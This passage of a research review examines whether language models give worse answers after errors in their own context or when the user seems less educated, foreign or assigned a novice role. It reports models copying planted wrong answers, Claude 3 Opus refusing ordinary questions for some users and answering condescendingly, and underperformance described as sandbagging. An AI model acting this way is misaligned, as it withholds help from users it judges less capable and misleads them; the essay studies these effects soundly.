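It is harder to tell whether the model is imitating a careless author or copying a pattern. The wrong totals followed no rule that the model could have adopted in place of addition, so it can't have copied a particular mistake. But in a history full of wrong totals, the answers have little to do with the words, and a model that learns from these examples might rely less on the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and learning from examples have the same root, since in both the model predicts the most likely continuation. They also compare self-conditioning to earlier findings that a model's personality drifts over a long conversation, in this case towards a personality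 that makes errors.

One way to tell the two apart would be to plant the errors in a different kind of work. If the history contained spelling mistakes or wrong dates but correct totals, the model would have no bad examples of addition to learn from. A drop in accuracy on later totals would then be good evidence that the model had inferred a careless author.

To see whether the effect occurs outside this artificial task, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs by AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions over many steps. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures rest on their own interpretation of each record, and an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may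 be stuck for other reasons.

### When thinking first helps

The Qwen3 models can either answer directly or write out their thinking first. With thinking switched on, they no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Simply asking a model to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma 3, an open model from Google without special training for reasoning, and accuracy still fell as the error rate in its history rose. They had to leave the earlier reasoning in the context, because otherwise the model stopped reasoning and imitated the bare answers in its history. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and the thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

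The researchers suggest two reasons why thinking models might be immune. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for reaching the right answer, may have made these models less prone to continue the text in the most likely way. Alternatively, the Qwen3 software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so each turn starts with less of the model's past in the context. Another of their experiments makes the second reason plausible. An ordinary Gemma 3 model kept going for longer when its context included only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it included, the better the model did.

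They also report that the thinking text did not refer back to earlier answers, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of accuracy. A step counts as correct only if the new total equals the last total plus the current word's number. A model that ignored its last total would have to add up all the words again, and if the last total was wrong, the correct new total would count as a wrong step. The result is easier to understand if the models did build on the last total and ignored only the signs of carelessness around it.

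### Wrong answers to the same question

A related experiment shows a limit to this protection. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a question along with a wrong answer to it. In one version, the user suggests the answer. In the other, the assistant has already given it in one or more earlier turns, and the user asks the question again without comment.

Three commercial models attempted 43 problems about geometric shapes 50 times each. The wrong answer was usually the model's own most common mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

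| Model | Question alone | After two wrong assistant turns | After a wrong suggestion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 24 to 27 percentage points even though it could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. That limit may have been too low for some problems, but the two experiments also differ in the kind of mistake in the context. In the running-total task, the mistakes concern earlier turns, and a model that works carefully on the current word can ignore them. In the Gemini experiment, the mistake is a proposed answer to the current question, and thinking about the question may well include thinking about that answer. Thinking seems to protect the Qwen3 models from the general effect of a bad history, but we can't infer that it protects a model from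 a specific wrong claim.

For each model, Nam and colleagues picked 50 programming problems that it had failed at the first attempt. On these problems, five wrong assistant turns lowered accuracy by 36% on average, and a wrong suggestion by the user lowered it by 45%. These figures therefore measure the effect of a wrong solution on a model's second attempt at a problem it finds difficult, and they probably don't apply to programming in general.

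The losses grew with repetition. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the small open model Qwen3-4B got 65% right without a planted answer, 59% after one wrong assistant turn and 49% after five. Gemma-2-2B fell from 41% to 24% and then to 16%. Nam and colleagues compare each result with a conversation that had no earlier turns, so some of the loss could come from the repetition itself rather than the errors. A history of correct or neutral turns, like the clean history in the running-total experiment, would have controlled for this.

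Nam and colleagues recorded which wrong answers the models gave, and this is the best evidence about the cause. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with four options each, they picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong options, so a model that had merely become careless would choose it in about a third of its errors. In the seven open models they tested, the share was between 45% and 87% after two wrong assistant turns and between 75% and 99% after ten. The models were mostly adopting the planted answer instead of making errors of their own. Gemma-2-2B came closest to the rate expected from carelessness. After the user suggested the planted answer, 35% of its errors matched it.

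Models also repeated correct answers that were already in the context. For five programming problems, the researchers planted a valid but unusual solution. One problem was to decide whether a single swap can put the letters a, b and c in order, and the planted program just listed the answer for all six arrangements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied this solution exactly. After five turns with a planted solution, it gave the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems. On questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally wrote about 49 different replies in 50 attempts, but only 8 when the context already contained one of its own replies five times. A correct program or an ordinary reply doesn't suggest an incompetent author, so these results point to copying.

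The models also copied opinions, which don't depend on skill. Nam and colleagues had them answer yes or no to controversial claims, then added to the context the answer each model rarely gave. The models switched to that answer 28% of the time when it appeared as the assistant's earlier reply, and 18% of the time when the user supported it. Flattering the user can't fully explain the switching, because the models followed what looked like their own past statements more often.

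### Does it help to know the answer?

Nam and colleagues compared how often a model solved each problem with and without the planted error. They conclude that the two rates are only weakly related, so a model can fail even on a problem it would otherwise solve reliably.

That is a fair summary for GPT-4.1, whose correlations were 0.13 and 0.22, where 1 would mean the problems kept exactly the same order of difficulty. It also fits the small open models after ten wrong turns, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.41. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.74, so the problems that had been easy mostly remained the easier ones. Repetition seems to overwhelm prior knowledge in some models but not in others.

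Nam and colleagues also tried to train away the weakness by rewarding three small models for correct answers to questions that came with planted errors. Compared with the same training without the errors, this raised accuracy by 43% when the wrong answer came from the assistant and by 60% when it came from the user. The benefit extended unevenly to tests not used for training. Qwen3-4B improved a great deal on questions about social situations but not at all on the tests of logical reasoning.

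Some of the gain may come from the model learning to avoid any answer already in the conversation. After three wrong assistant turns, Gemma-2-2B scored 4% on GPQA Diamond with ordinary training and 34% when trained with planted errors. But the model trained with planted errors got only 14% right when it received the questions alone. Ruling out the planted wrong answer and guessing among the other three options would give 33%. Planting correct answers instead would show whether the model had learned to judge answers or only to avoid them.

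The training also helped less when the models had to recover from mistakes they had made themselves. Nam and colleagues point out that a model in that situation has two problems, the wrong answer in its context and whatever caused it to make the mistake. Ignoring the wrong answer doesn't fix the cause.

### One wrong number in a ledger

In these experiments, each turn was scored as entirely right or wrong. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several parts of each answer separately, which better shows how an error spreads. The model keeps a ledger for 400 steps. Each record contains a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model has to write how many records it has processed so far, repeat the code in capitals, add the two numbers and copy the string. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Serval mainly tested Qwen3-8B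 with thinking turned off, in 20 runs on each of two computers, and left the model's own answers in its context.

The model got worse at recognising duplicates after step 200. Self-conditioning could be responsible, so Serval looked only at steps the model reached without making any mistakes. The error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one computer and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on the other. These counts include few errors, and Serval chose this check after seeing the data. The late steps were also harder, because some duplicates then referred to records 150 or 300 steps back. Still, the result is a reason not to blame every late failure on earlier ones.

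By contrast, the model never got the record count wrong without interference, in 8,000 steps on either computer. Serval then changed one number in the model's history, at or just after step 100, to make the count ten too high. Between 16 and 20 steps later, it was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs. When he repeated the experiment with a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number, usually at the next step.

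Here the model kept counting correctly from a false starting point, like the colleague who trusts the subtotal. Serval notes that several mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. The model may treat the last number as authoritative, apply a rule of adding one, or continue the visible sequence. The instructions also required it to carry the count forward. A lower level of skill isn't needed to explain the result, because the model made no new counting mistakes.

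Errors can also start without an earlier error. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both computers. In a shorter version with 200 steps, it went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, and 37% of all lines had a wrong count. An exact reminder before every message prevented these errors completely, while neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. He could test this in 15 runs. In five of them the model never returned to the true count, and in four others it recovered but later went wrong again.

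The runs with irrelevant text also test level inference, though Serval did not design them to. On one computer, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count, so the model was usually reading a ledger full of mistakes. If it had inferred that the bookkeeper was careless, it should also have made more mistakes in the sums and codes. It made slightly fewer, with mistakes in 0.58% of the steps compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. On the other computer the two rates were almost equal, though the results there are also consistent with an increase of up to about 60%.

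This counts against a large general drop in skill. But a count that is off by one or two and still rises steadily looks quite orderly, so a reader who hasn't tracked the records from the beginning would see little sign that the bookkeeper is careless. The random wrong totals in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues looked much worse, and the model's accuracy did fall in that experiment.

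## Cues about the user: education, language and writing style

In the experiments with code and ledgers, the mistakes were part of the work the model was continuing. In a chat, the user writes the careless text and the model writes the reply, so the user's spelling, dialect or schooling is direct evidence about them but only indirect evidence about whoever answers. Even so, some chat models have answered fewer questions correctly for users who seemed foreign or less educated. The drop in accuracy was large in one model and close to zero in another, and part of it came from refusals.

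### Matching a level and fitting an audience

Fitting a reply to an audience is different from matching the audience's level. A doctor explaining diabetes to a child fits the audience by using short words and leaving out the biochemistry, but still says that the problem is insulin. A doctor who began to make a child's mistakes would be matching the child's level. Both change the vocabulary and length of a reply, so those features can't show which has happened. On a question with one right answer, only matching lowers the score, because the right answer is the same for every listener.

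*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives an example of a model fitting its answers to the user. The researchers told ChatGPT that a British or an American speaker had given a definition, and asked for the word it defined, such as "flat" (British) or "apartment" (American) for a home on one floor of a building. ChatGPT gave the American word 93% of the time for American speakers and 91% for British ones. The shift is small, and both words are correct.

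Whether a text predictor should also match the user's level depends on who answers whom in its training data, just as a chess model's response to blunders depends on who plays whom. Suppose experts get 95% of questions right and novices 60%. If experts write 80% of the replies to novices' questions, as they might on a homework forum, and novices write the rest, the expected accuracy of a reply is 88%. It falls to 67% if experts write only 20%, as they might in a chat between classmates. Post-training should weaken this dependence, since it trains the model to answer as a knowledgeable assistant whoever is asking.

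Post-training has mixed effects on how much a model copies the other speaker's style. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) scored how much of the wording in a reply is new to the conversation. People scored 0.76, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 0.68 and its post-trained version scored 0.73. The base model therefore reused more of the other speaker's words than people do, and post-training removed about two thirds of the difference. But in their use of proper nouns, the base model converged on the other speaker about as much as people do, and the post-trained model converged more than twice as much. Neither measure covers whether the replies were correct.

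### Biographies in front of the question

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues put a short biography of a "very educated" or a "very uneducated" user before each TruthfulQA question. The models gave the uneducated user less accurate answers. Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, a word that other researchers also use for deliberate underperformance.

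*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) points out that the earlier study used a single set of questions and models unavailable to the public. The earlier study also gave no score for the questions without a biography, so the gap could mean that a user's lack of education lowers accuracy or that a user's education raises it.

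Poole-Dayan and colleagues added this control. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, all multiple-choice. Their main biographies combined a stated background with a writing style. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, says that he "didn't get much schoolin'", while Alexei, from a Russian village, writes broken English. In a further experiment, they kept the language and hobbies nearly the same within each pair of biographies and varied only the education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in that experiment.

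| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
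| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant effect here, but six other biographies of less educated users, from the United States, Iran and China, lowered its SciQ score by two to three points.

Llama 3 8B lost at least 11 points on SciQ with every user biography, and it did worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one. On TruthfulQA, it did best for the uneducated Iranian. These results don't fit the idea that the model matches the user's level. Adding any biography seems to have changed this small model's scores, raising or lowering them depending on the test.

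Only Claude 3 Opus did worse for the less educated user in every pair. On SciQ, its score fell by 3.9 points for the uneducated American and 0.8 for the educated Iranian, compared with no biography. It fell by 26.3 points for the uneducated Iranian, though the drop would have been about 4.7 if the effects of lack of schooling and Iranian origin simply added up.

### Refusals and replies in the user's voice

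Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored refusals as wrong answers. Claude refused 3.6% of questions when the prompt included no user biography and 10.9% when the biography described a less educated foreigner. For educated foreigners and less educated Americans, the rate was between 3% and 4%.

Their figures suggest that refusals explain roughly half of Claude's loss of accuracy. Its accuracy, averaged over the two tests and five of the biographies of less educated foreigners, fell from about 87% to 76%. On the questions it answered, its accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%. This estimate is rough because the refusal rate covers a slightly different set of biographies.

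Some refusals look like misplaced safety behaviour. When the uneducated Russian user asked which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. It answered that the bombs were nuclear when the prompt had no biography. In other cases, it declined because the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience. Claude answered the same questions for other users, so it was withholding knowledge it had.

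Claude also sometimes wrote as if it were the user. In a folksy voice like Jimmy's, it wrote that it "ain't never heard of no amniotic eggs" and that its schooling had been practical. This is a very literal form of implicit persona adoption, in which the model takes on the user's ignorance along with the accent. The prompt was somewhat ambiguous because it was a first-person biography followed directly by a question. A model could read the biography as a description of the character who should answer, much like the assigned roles in the next section.

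Claude sometimes adopted the accent and still answered correctly. It said in broken English that the Greeks and Romans had painted their statues in vivid colours, which is true, and it addressed another correct answer, about bar graphs, to Alexei by name. The accent alone is therefore poor evidence of a lower skill level. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged the language condescending, patronizing or mocking in 44% of the cases they reviewed for less educated users, and in under 1% for educated ones. A condescending reply can be a serious failure even if the answer is correct.

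### Stereotypes or raters who rewarded agreement

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models learned a prejudice from their training data. They cite research in which native English speakers judged non-native speakers to be less intelligent, competent and trustworthy. A model trained on text by such people, and on fiction with ignorant villagers, could associate a poor foreign background with wrong answers. Because the two traits together describe a stock character, this would help explain why the combination lowered Claude's scores by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

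Their other suggestion concerns post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. Raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to offer less educated users popular errors. The user wouldn't have to suggest a wrong answer, as users did in the previous section, because the model could infer which error the user is likely to believe.

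Results on part of TruthfulQA give this idea some support. Its writers designed 437 of the 817 questions to target weaknesses in a model's truthfulness. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, the main biographies of less educated users lowered accuracy significantly on these questions but not on the other 380. However, a model that simply imitated an uneducated person would also repeat popular misconceptions. Raters' preference for having their beliefs confirmed is also unlikely to explain Claude's large loss of accuracy on SciQ, because most of its questions test a technical term that few people have any prior belief about.

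Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same biographies on a base model and its post-trained version. A loss that comes from stereotypes in text should already appear in the base model, while one that raters taught should appear only after post-training. The base model's prompt would have to make clear that someone other than the user is answering, or the model might continue in the user's voice.

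### Typos, dialect and non-native English

In most real conversations, users don't describe their background, so any evidence of their education comes from how they write. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied such cues in medical questions, testing GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They added typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little technical skill, and rewrote messages in "uncertain" or "colorful" language. They also changed or removed the patient's gender in cases where it was irrelevant to treatment.

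The first column of figures shows the percentage-point rise in wrong advice to manage a condition at home, based on patients' messages. The researchers subtracted from this rise the variation they found by rerunning the original message. The second column shows the change in diagnostic accuracy on a separate set of written cases.

| Change to the text | Wrong advice to manage at home | Diagnostic accuracy |
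|---|---|---|
| Typos | +1.8 | −7.0 |
| Extra spaces | +3.1 | −8.7 |
| All lower case | +4.6 | −7.7 |
| All capitals | +2.9 | −8.0 |
| Exclamation marks | +3.1 | −5.2 |
| Gender swapped | +5.1 | −7.7 |
| Gender removed | +3.3 | −8.5 |
| Uncertain language | +2.3 | not tested |
| Colorful language | +5.9 | not tested |

Typos harmed diagnosis slightly less than changing the patient's gender did, and harmed advice about home care much less. If the models had inferred from the typos that the patient was less educated and matched their answers to that level, typos should have done more harm than the change of gender. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness, meaning that the models' answers are sensitive to changes that should not matter, and say they don't expect any particular change to have the same effect every time.

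The advice about home care also has a possible explanation that involves neither matching nor fitting. Dramatic language may lead a model to conclude that the patient is exaggerating and that the illness is less severe. Using style as evidence about the patient's condition can be a harmful mistake, but it doesn't require the model to imitate a less competent doctor. For these patient messages, overall accuracy did not change, although more of the errors involved too little care. Doctors may also react to style, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when only the gender or style of a case changed.

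Dialect is difficult to test in a different way, because the question itself has to be rewritten. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared models' accuracy on questions in Standard American English and on versions in African American English. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy on the African American English versions was lower by an average of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. The models may have associated the dialect with lower competence, but they may also have understood the questions less well, or the rewriting may have changed the meaning of some questions.

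*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) deals with the last problem by having people write the dialect versions of more than 1,200 questions with known answers. It also notes that many English speakers have trouble understanding the dialect, so a model trained mainly on their writing may too. Asking the model to restate each question in standard English before answering would give some idea of how much it misunderstood. A cleaner test would put the dialect in an earlier, unrelated message and leave the question in standard English, so that any drop in accuracy couldn't come from the question being harder to parse.

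The most extensive study of non-native English is *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026). It started with requests Chinese users had made to chatbots for help with writing. A model translated these into English at four levels of skill in each of five respects, including organization, vocabulary and spelling. Then 34 open models answered a sample of 5,000 prompts.

The models did not substantially copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but prompts with weaker organization or vocabulary received replies that were weaker in the same respect. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the prompt raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. If the relationship is linear, moving a prompt from the lowest to the highest level in one respect would raise the quality of the reply by 0.12 to 0.42 points.

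Much of this effect could come from the model giving users what they want rather than matching their skill level, since a user who writes in simple words may want a simple answer. The prompts with low-quality content were also deliberately vague, and any writer would have less information to use in answering them. The scores came from another language model, which agreed only moderately with human judges. Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of answers on open-ended tasks, so their results can't show whether a model would make more errors on factual questions for the same users.

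### Reading and changing the model's picture of its user

A model can adapt to its user only if it has some estimate of who the user is. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such an estimate inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They trained linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations, and built TalkTuner, a chat window that displays these estimates and lets the user change them.

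For the education probes, the researchers generated 4,500 conversations in which a language model played users with some schooling, a high school education or a college education. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot begins to state the user's education. The best probe identified the level correctly in 96% of conversations it had not been trained on. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the model computes an estimate of the user's education and that the probe doesn't just pick up words from the text.

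The unfinished sentence could have prompted the model to form an estimate it would not otherwise have made. A second set of probes avoids this problem because Chen and colleagues trained them on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. These probes were 93% accurate for education.

The artificial conversations are a weakness because GPT-4 could not reliably determine a user's education from them unless the text stated it. The probes may therefore have relied partly on patterns in how the model playing the users wrote. When 19 people tried the system, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Most of these people were students or researchers, so the trial provides little evidence about less educated users.

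To change the model's estimate of the user's education, Chen and colleagues used a probe's weights as a steering vector in ten layers while the model wrote its reply. They asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on education. The model answered each question twice, once with the estimate pushed towards college and once with it pushed towards some schooling. GPT-4 then judged which reply was meant for which user. With the second set of probes, it was right on all 30 questions, compared with about 15 expected from guessing.

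This is good evidence that the direction Chen and colleagues changed causally affects the replies. The user's words were the same in both cases, so typos or a harder question can't explain the difference. But the test doesn't distinguish matching from fitting, because the questions were chosen to allow different answers for different people, and GPT-4 judged which user a reply suited, not whether it was correct.

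In one of their examples, the chatbot contradicted itself on a factual question. Asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The model seems to have gone beyond choosing cheaper options for a poorer user and changed what it said was available. This differs from a drop in skill, but it shows that adapting to an audience can also produce false statements.

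A chat model could represent a user as uneducated without lowering the level of its own answers, just as Maia-2 takes separate ratings for the player and the opponent. To test whether the model's estimate of the user's education affects its accuracy, researchers could steer that estimate while the model answers SciQ questions, with no biography in the prompt. They would count refusals separately and compare the result with the effect of steering with random vectors of the same size. If accuracy fell only when they pushed the estimate towards less schooling, the estimate would be affecting the level of the answers and not only their style.

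### Repetitions and newer models

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to replicate the education effect in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* and did not find it. They tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, on 750 reasoning problems they had checked by hand. Compared with prompts without a biography, biographies of very educated and very uneducated users each lowered average accuracy by about 1%, and neither drop was statistically significant. The models did 0.1% better for the uneducated user than for the educated one.

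The result makes a large general effect unlikely, but it doesn't contradict the findings of Poole-Dayan and colleagues. The average covers six models, and if only one lost four points, as Claude did for the uneducated American, the average would fall by 0.7 points. The problems also tested reasoning instead of popular misconceptions, and the models could work through a problem before answering, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues had told their models to give only one of the answer choices. Vaugrante and colleagues also complain that Perez and colleagues described their set-up in too little detail for anyone to repeat it exactly.

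Later studies have found effects that depend on more than the user's education. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on factual questions from users with different backgrounds. Accuracy usually fell when the user's background was unrelated to the question, by up to 55% of its original value on a set of biomedical questions. On the same set, a relevant background raised accuracy for almost all the models, and the gain was statistically significant for DeepSeek-R1 and two Claude models.

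A model that matched its user's level would do better for a biomedical expert. But relevant details in the prompt could also help the model recall the subject, and irrelevant ones could distract it. Comparing an expert in an unrelated field with an uneducated user would help separate these explanations. Llama 3 8B's large drop in SciQ score for the educated American suggests that distraction alone can lower scores, at least in a small model.

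How a trait is conveyed may matter as much as the trait itself. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) gave models the same user traits through different cues and got different results. A null result with stated biographies therefore doesn't show that typos or dialect are harmless, and vice versa.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested a different cue, the language of the question, on four recent models. It gave them 433 engineering questions in Persian and in English, and found no statistically significant difference in their average score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 0.2 percentage points better in Persian and Grok 4 did 2.5 points better in English, but neither difference was significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, so a smaller effect remains possible.

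Writing in Persian suggests that a user comes from Iran, and that cue contributed to Claude 3 Opus's worst results in 2024. But a doctoral entrance exam also suggests a well-educated user, and even Claude 3 Opus did only slightly worse for such users in the paired biographies. The null result is better evidence that these models understand technical Persian than that they ignore a user's lack of schooling.

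None of these later studies tested newer models with the biographies and questions that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used. The models, cues and tests all changed between studies, so the results can't show whether the effect has shrunk. A direct replication should include the biographies of less educated foreign users, for whom the loss was largest, and report refusals and wrong answers separately. It should also put the biography in an earlier message and have the assistant reply to it before the question, so that the model is less likely to answer in the user's voice.

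## Assigned roles: experts, novices and children

Claude 3 Opus sometimes treated the user's biography as a description of the character who should answer. A prompt can also assign that character openly, as in "You are a lawyer". If stating a model's level outright hardly changes its score, we shouldn't assume that subtler cues, such as a few typos, change it much. In most tests, expert roles have had little effect on accuracy. Novice roles have sometimes lowered it a great deal, but often the model still shows far more knowledge than the novice should have.

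### Expert roles and right answers

Early guides to ChatGPT recommended starting a prompt with "Act as" and a profession. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice on open models from four families, using 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. The models answered 2,410 MMLU questions with and without a sentence assigning one of these roles. No role raised accuracy significantly, and some lowered it. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, none of the 162 roles changed accuracy significantly.

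When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, accuracy rose considerably. But it would rise even if the roles affected answers at random, because each question has 162 chances of a right answer. The gain is only useful if someone can pick the role in advance, and Zheng and colleagues' methods for doing this often did no better than choosing at random.

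They also tried naming the listener, as in "You are talking to a lawyer". These prompts led to slightly higher accuracy than prompts that gave the model the same role.

An occupation indicates skill only roughly, since a lawyer may be good or bad at law and is probably average at chemistry. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) varied the level of skill more directly. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. An expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved on the most tasks, 37%, when the expertise matched the topic of each question, such as an expert in ancient history instead of history in general. With even narrower experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

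The same models also played people with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. Each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, so going from the lowest level to the highest added only about 3.5 points. Accuracy rose with education in more than half of the tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship.

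### Deeper answers that break the rules

Tests whose questions have one right answer can miss changes in how a model explains something. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions in medicine, law and four other fields. It answered each question in four ways: with no role, as a general expert in the field, and in a specialist role chosen to suit the question from a list of 38 by each of two methods. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them.

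The average scores ranged from 4.35 to 4.39, and the prompt without a role scored highest. With the better method of choosing a specialist, a rise in depth from 3.64 to 3.92 was nearly cancelled out by a fall in clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, at 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one. Specialist roles helped slightly with requests for advice but hurt slightly with requests to explain a concept.

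The answers with specialist roles were also much longer, and model judges tend to prefer long answers, so some of the extra depth may only be extra text. Ji, Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison (*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, 2026) and report that the gain in depth remained after they controlled for length. They took real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, and compared each request with and without the role. They added the same rules to both versions, such as a word limit or a banned keyword, which a program could check. The table shows how much the role changed each score, as a percentage of its scale.

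| Model | Following the rules | Correct facts and methods | Expert depth | No unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +6.1 | +19.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +6.6 | +18.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.1 | +8.0 | +19.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +9.1 | +19.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +4.5 | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +1.6 | +10.5 | −1.6 |
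| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

All eight models broke the added rules much more often when they had a role. In one example, a user asked for a short hospital guideline with no commas and its title in double angle brackets. The model followed these rules without a role. When given the role of a cardiologist, it gave more clinical detail but broke the rules and made up a reference. Ji and colleagues warn that roles encourage such inventions, although the scores in the last column changed little and two of them rose.

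Seven of the eight models became more accurate about the subject, so the loss in rule-following doesn't seem to reflect lower skill. But if a program accepts answers only in a fixed format, as in LLM Chess, an expert role may lower a model's score even when it improves the model's understanding of the task.

### Names, colours and personalities

Some details in a role have nothing to do with skill. For example, Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that their name was Gustavo or that their favourite colour was green. In the worst case, this lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. That figure exaggerates the usual effect, because for each task they recorded the worst result among twelve names or six colours. But irrelevant details also lowered accuracy significantly when they averaged over all of them, and larger models were no less sensitive.

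Personality prompts had similar effects in *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One prompt told the model to value logic and consistency, like the Thinking type in the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. The other told it to value empathy and personal values, like the Feeling type. Both prompts lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, for all three small open models tested, by between 0.85 and 5.65 percentage points.

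The logic prompt lowered accuracy on science questions in all three models, though by slightly less than the empathy prompt. If the models had taken on the skill of the character described, a prompt asking for logic should not have lowered accuracy. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from putting any personality instruction before the question.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to show each of the two personalities without extra instructions, using pairs of answers in which one fitted the personality better. Across four models and three tests, 22 of the 24 scores stayed within 1.2 points of the original model's, and none of the ARC-Easy scores fell by more than 0.85 points. But training also changed the personality less than prompting did. In one model, the share of Feeling answers on the questionnaire went from 63% to 83% or 39% with training, depending on the target personality,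 and to 94% or 9% with prompts. The trained models may have kept their scores partly because their character had changed less.

### Children in a guessing game

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) points out that research on personas has mostly dealt with competent characters, whose traits developers already train models to have. A character who should fail is a harder test. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six.

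They used two classic tests of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. In one, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Many three-year-olds choose the drawer, because they know the chocolate is there, while most children of four and a half correctly choose the cupboard. In the other test, a candy box turns out to contain pencils, and the child has to say what a twin sister will expect to find in it.

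Milička and colleagues had the model play a child in three ways. A plain prompt gave the child's age. In a longer one, they told the model it was an expert in child development, asked it to explain what children understand at each age, and had it write the child's lines. The third prompt gave no age and placed the test after about 100 lines of real conversation between a parent and a child. Across 1,296 trials, answers generally became more accurate and more complex as the simulated child's age rose.

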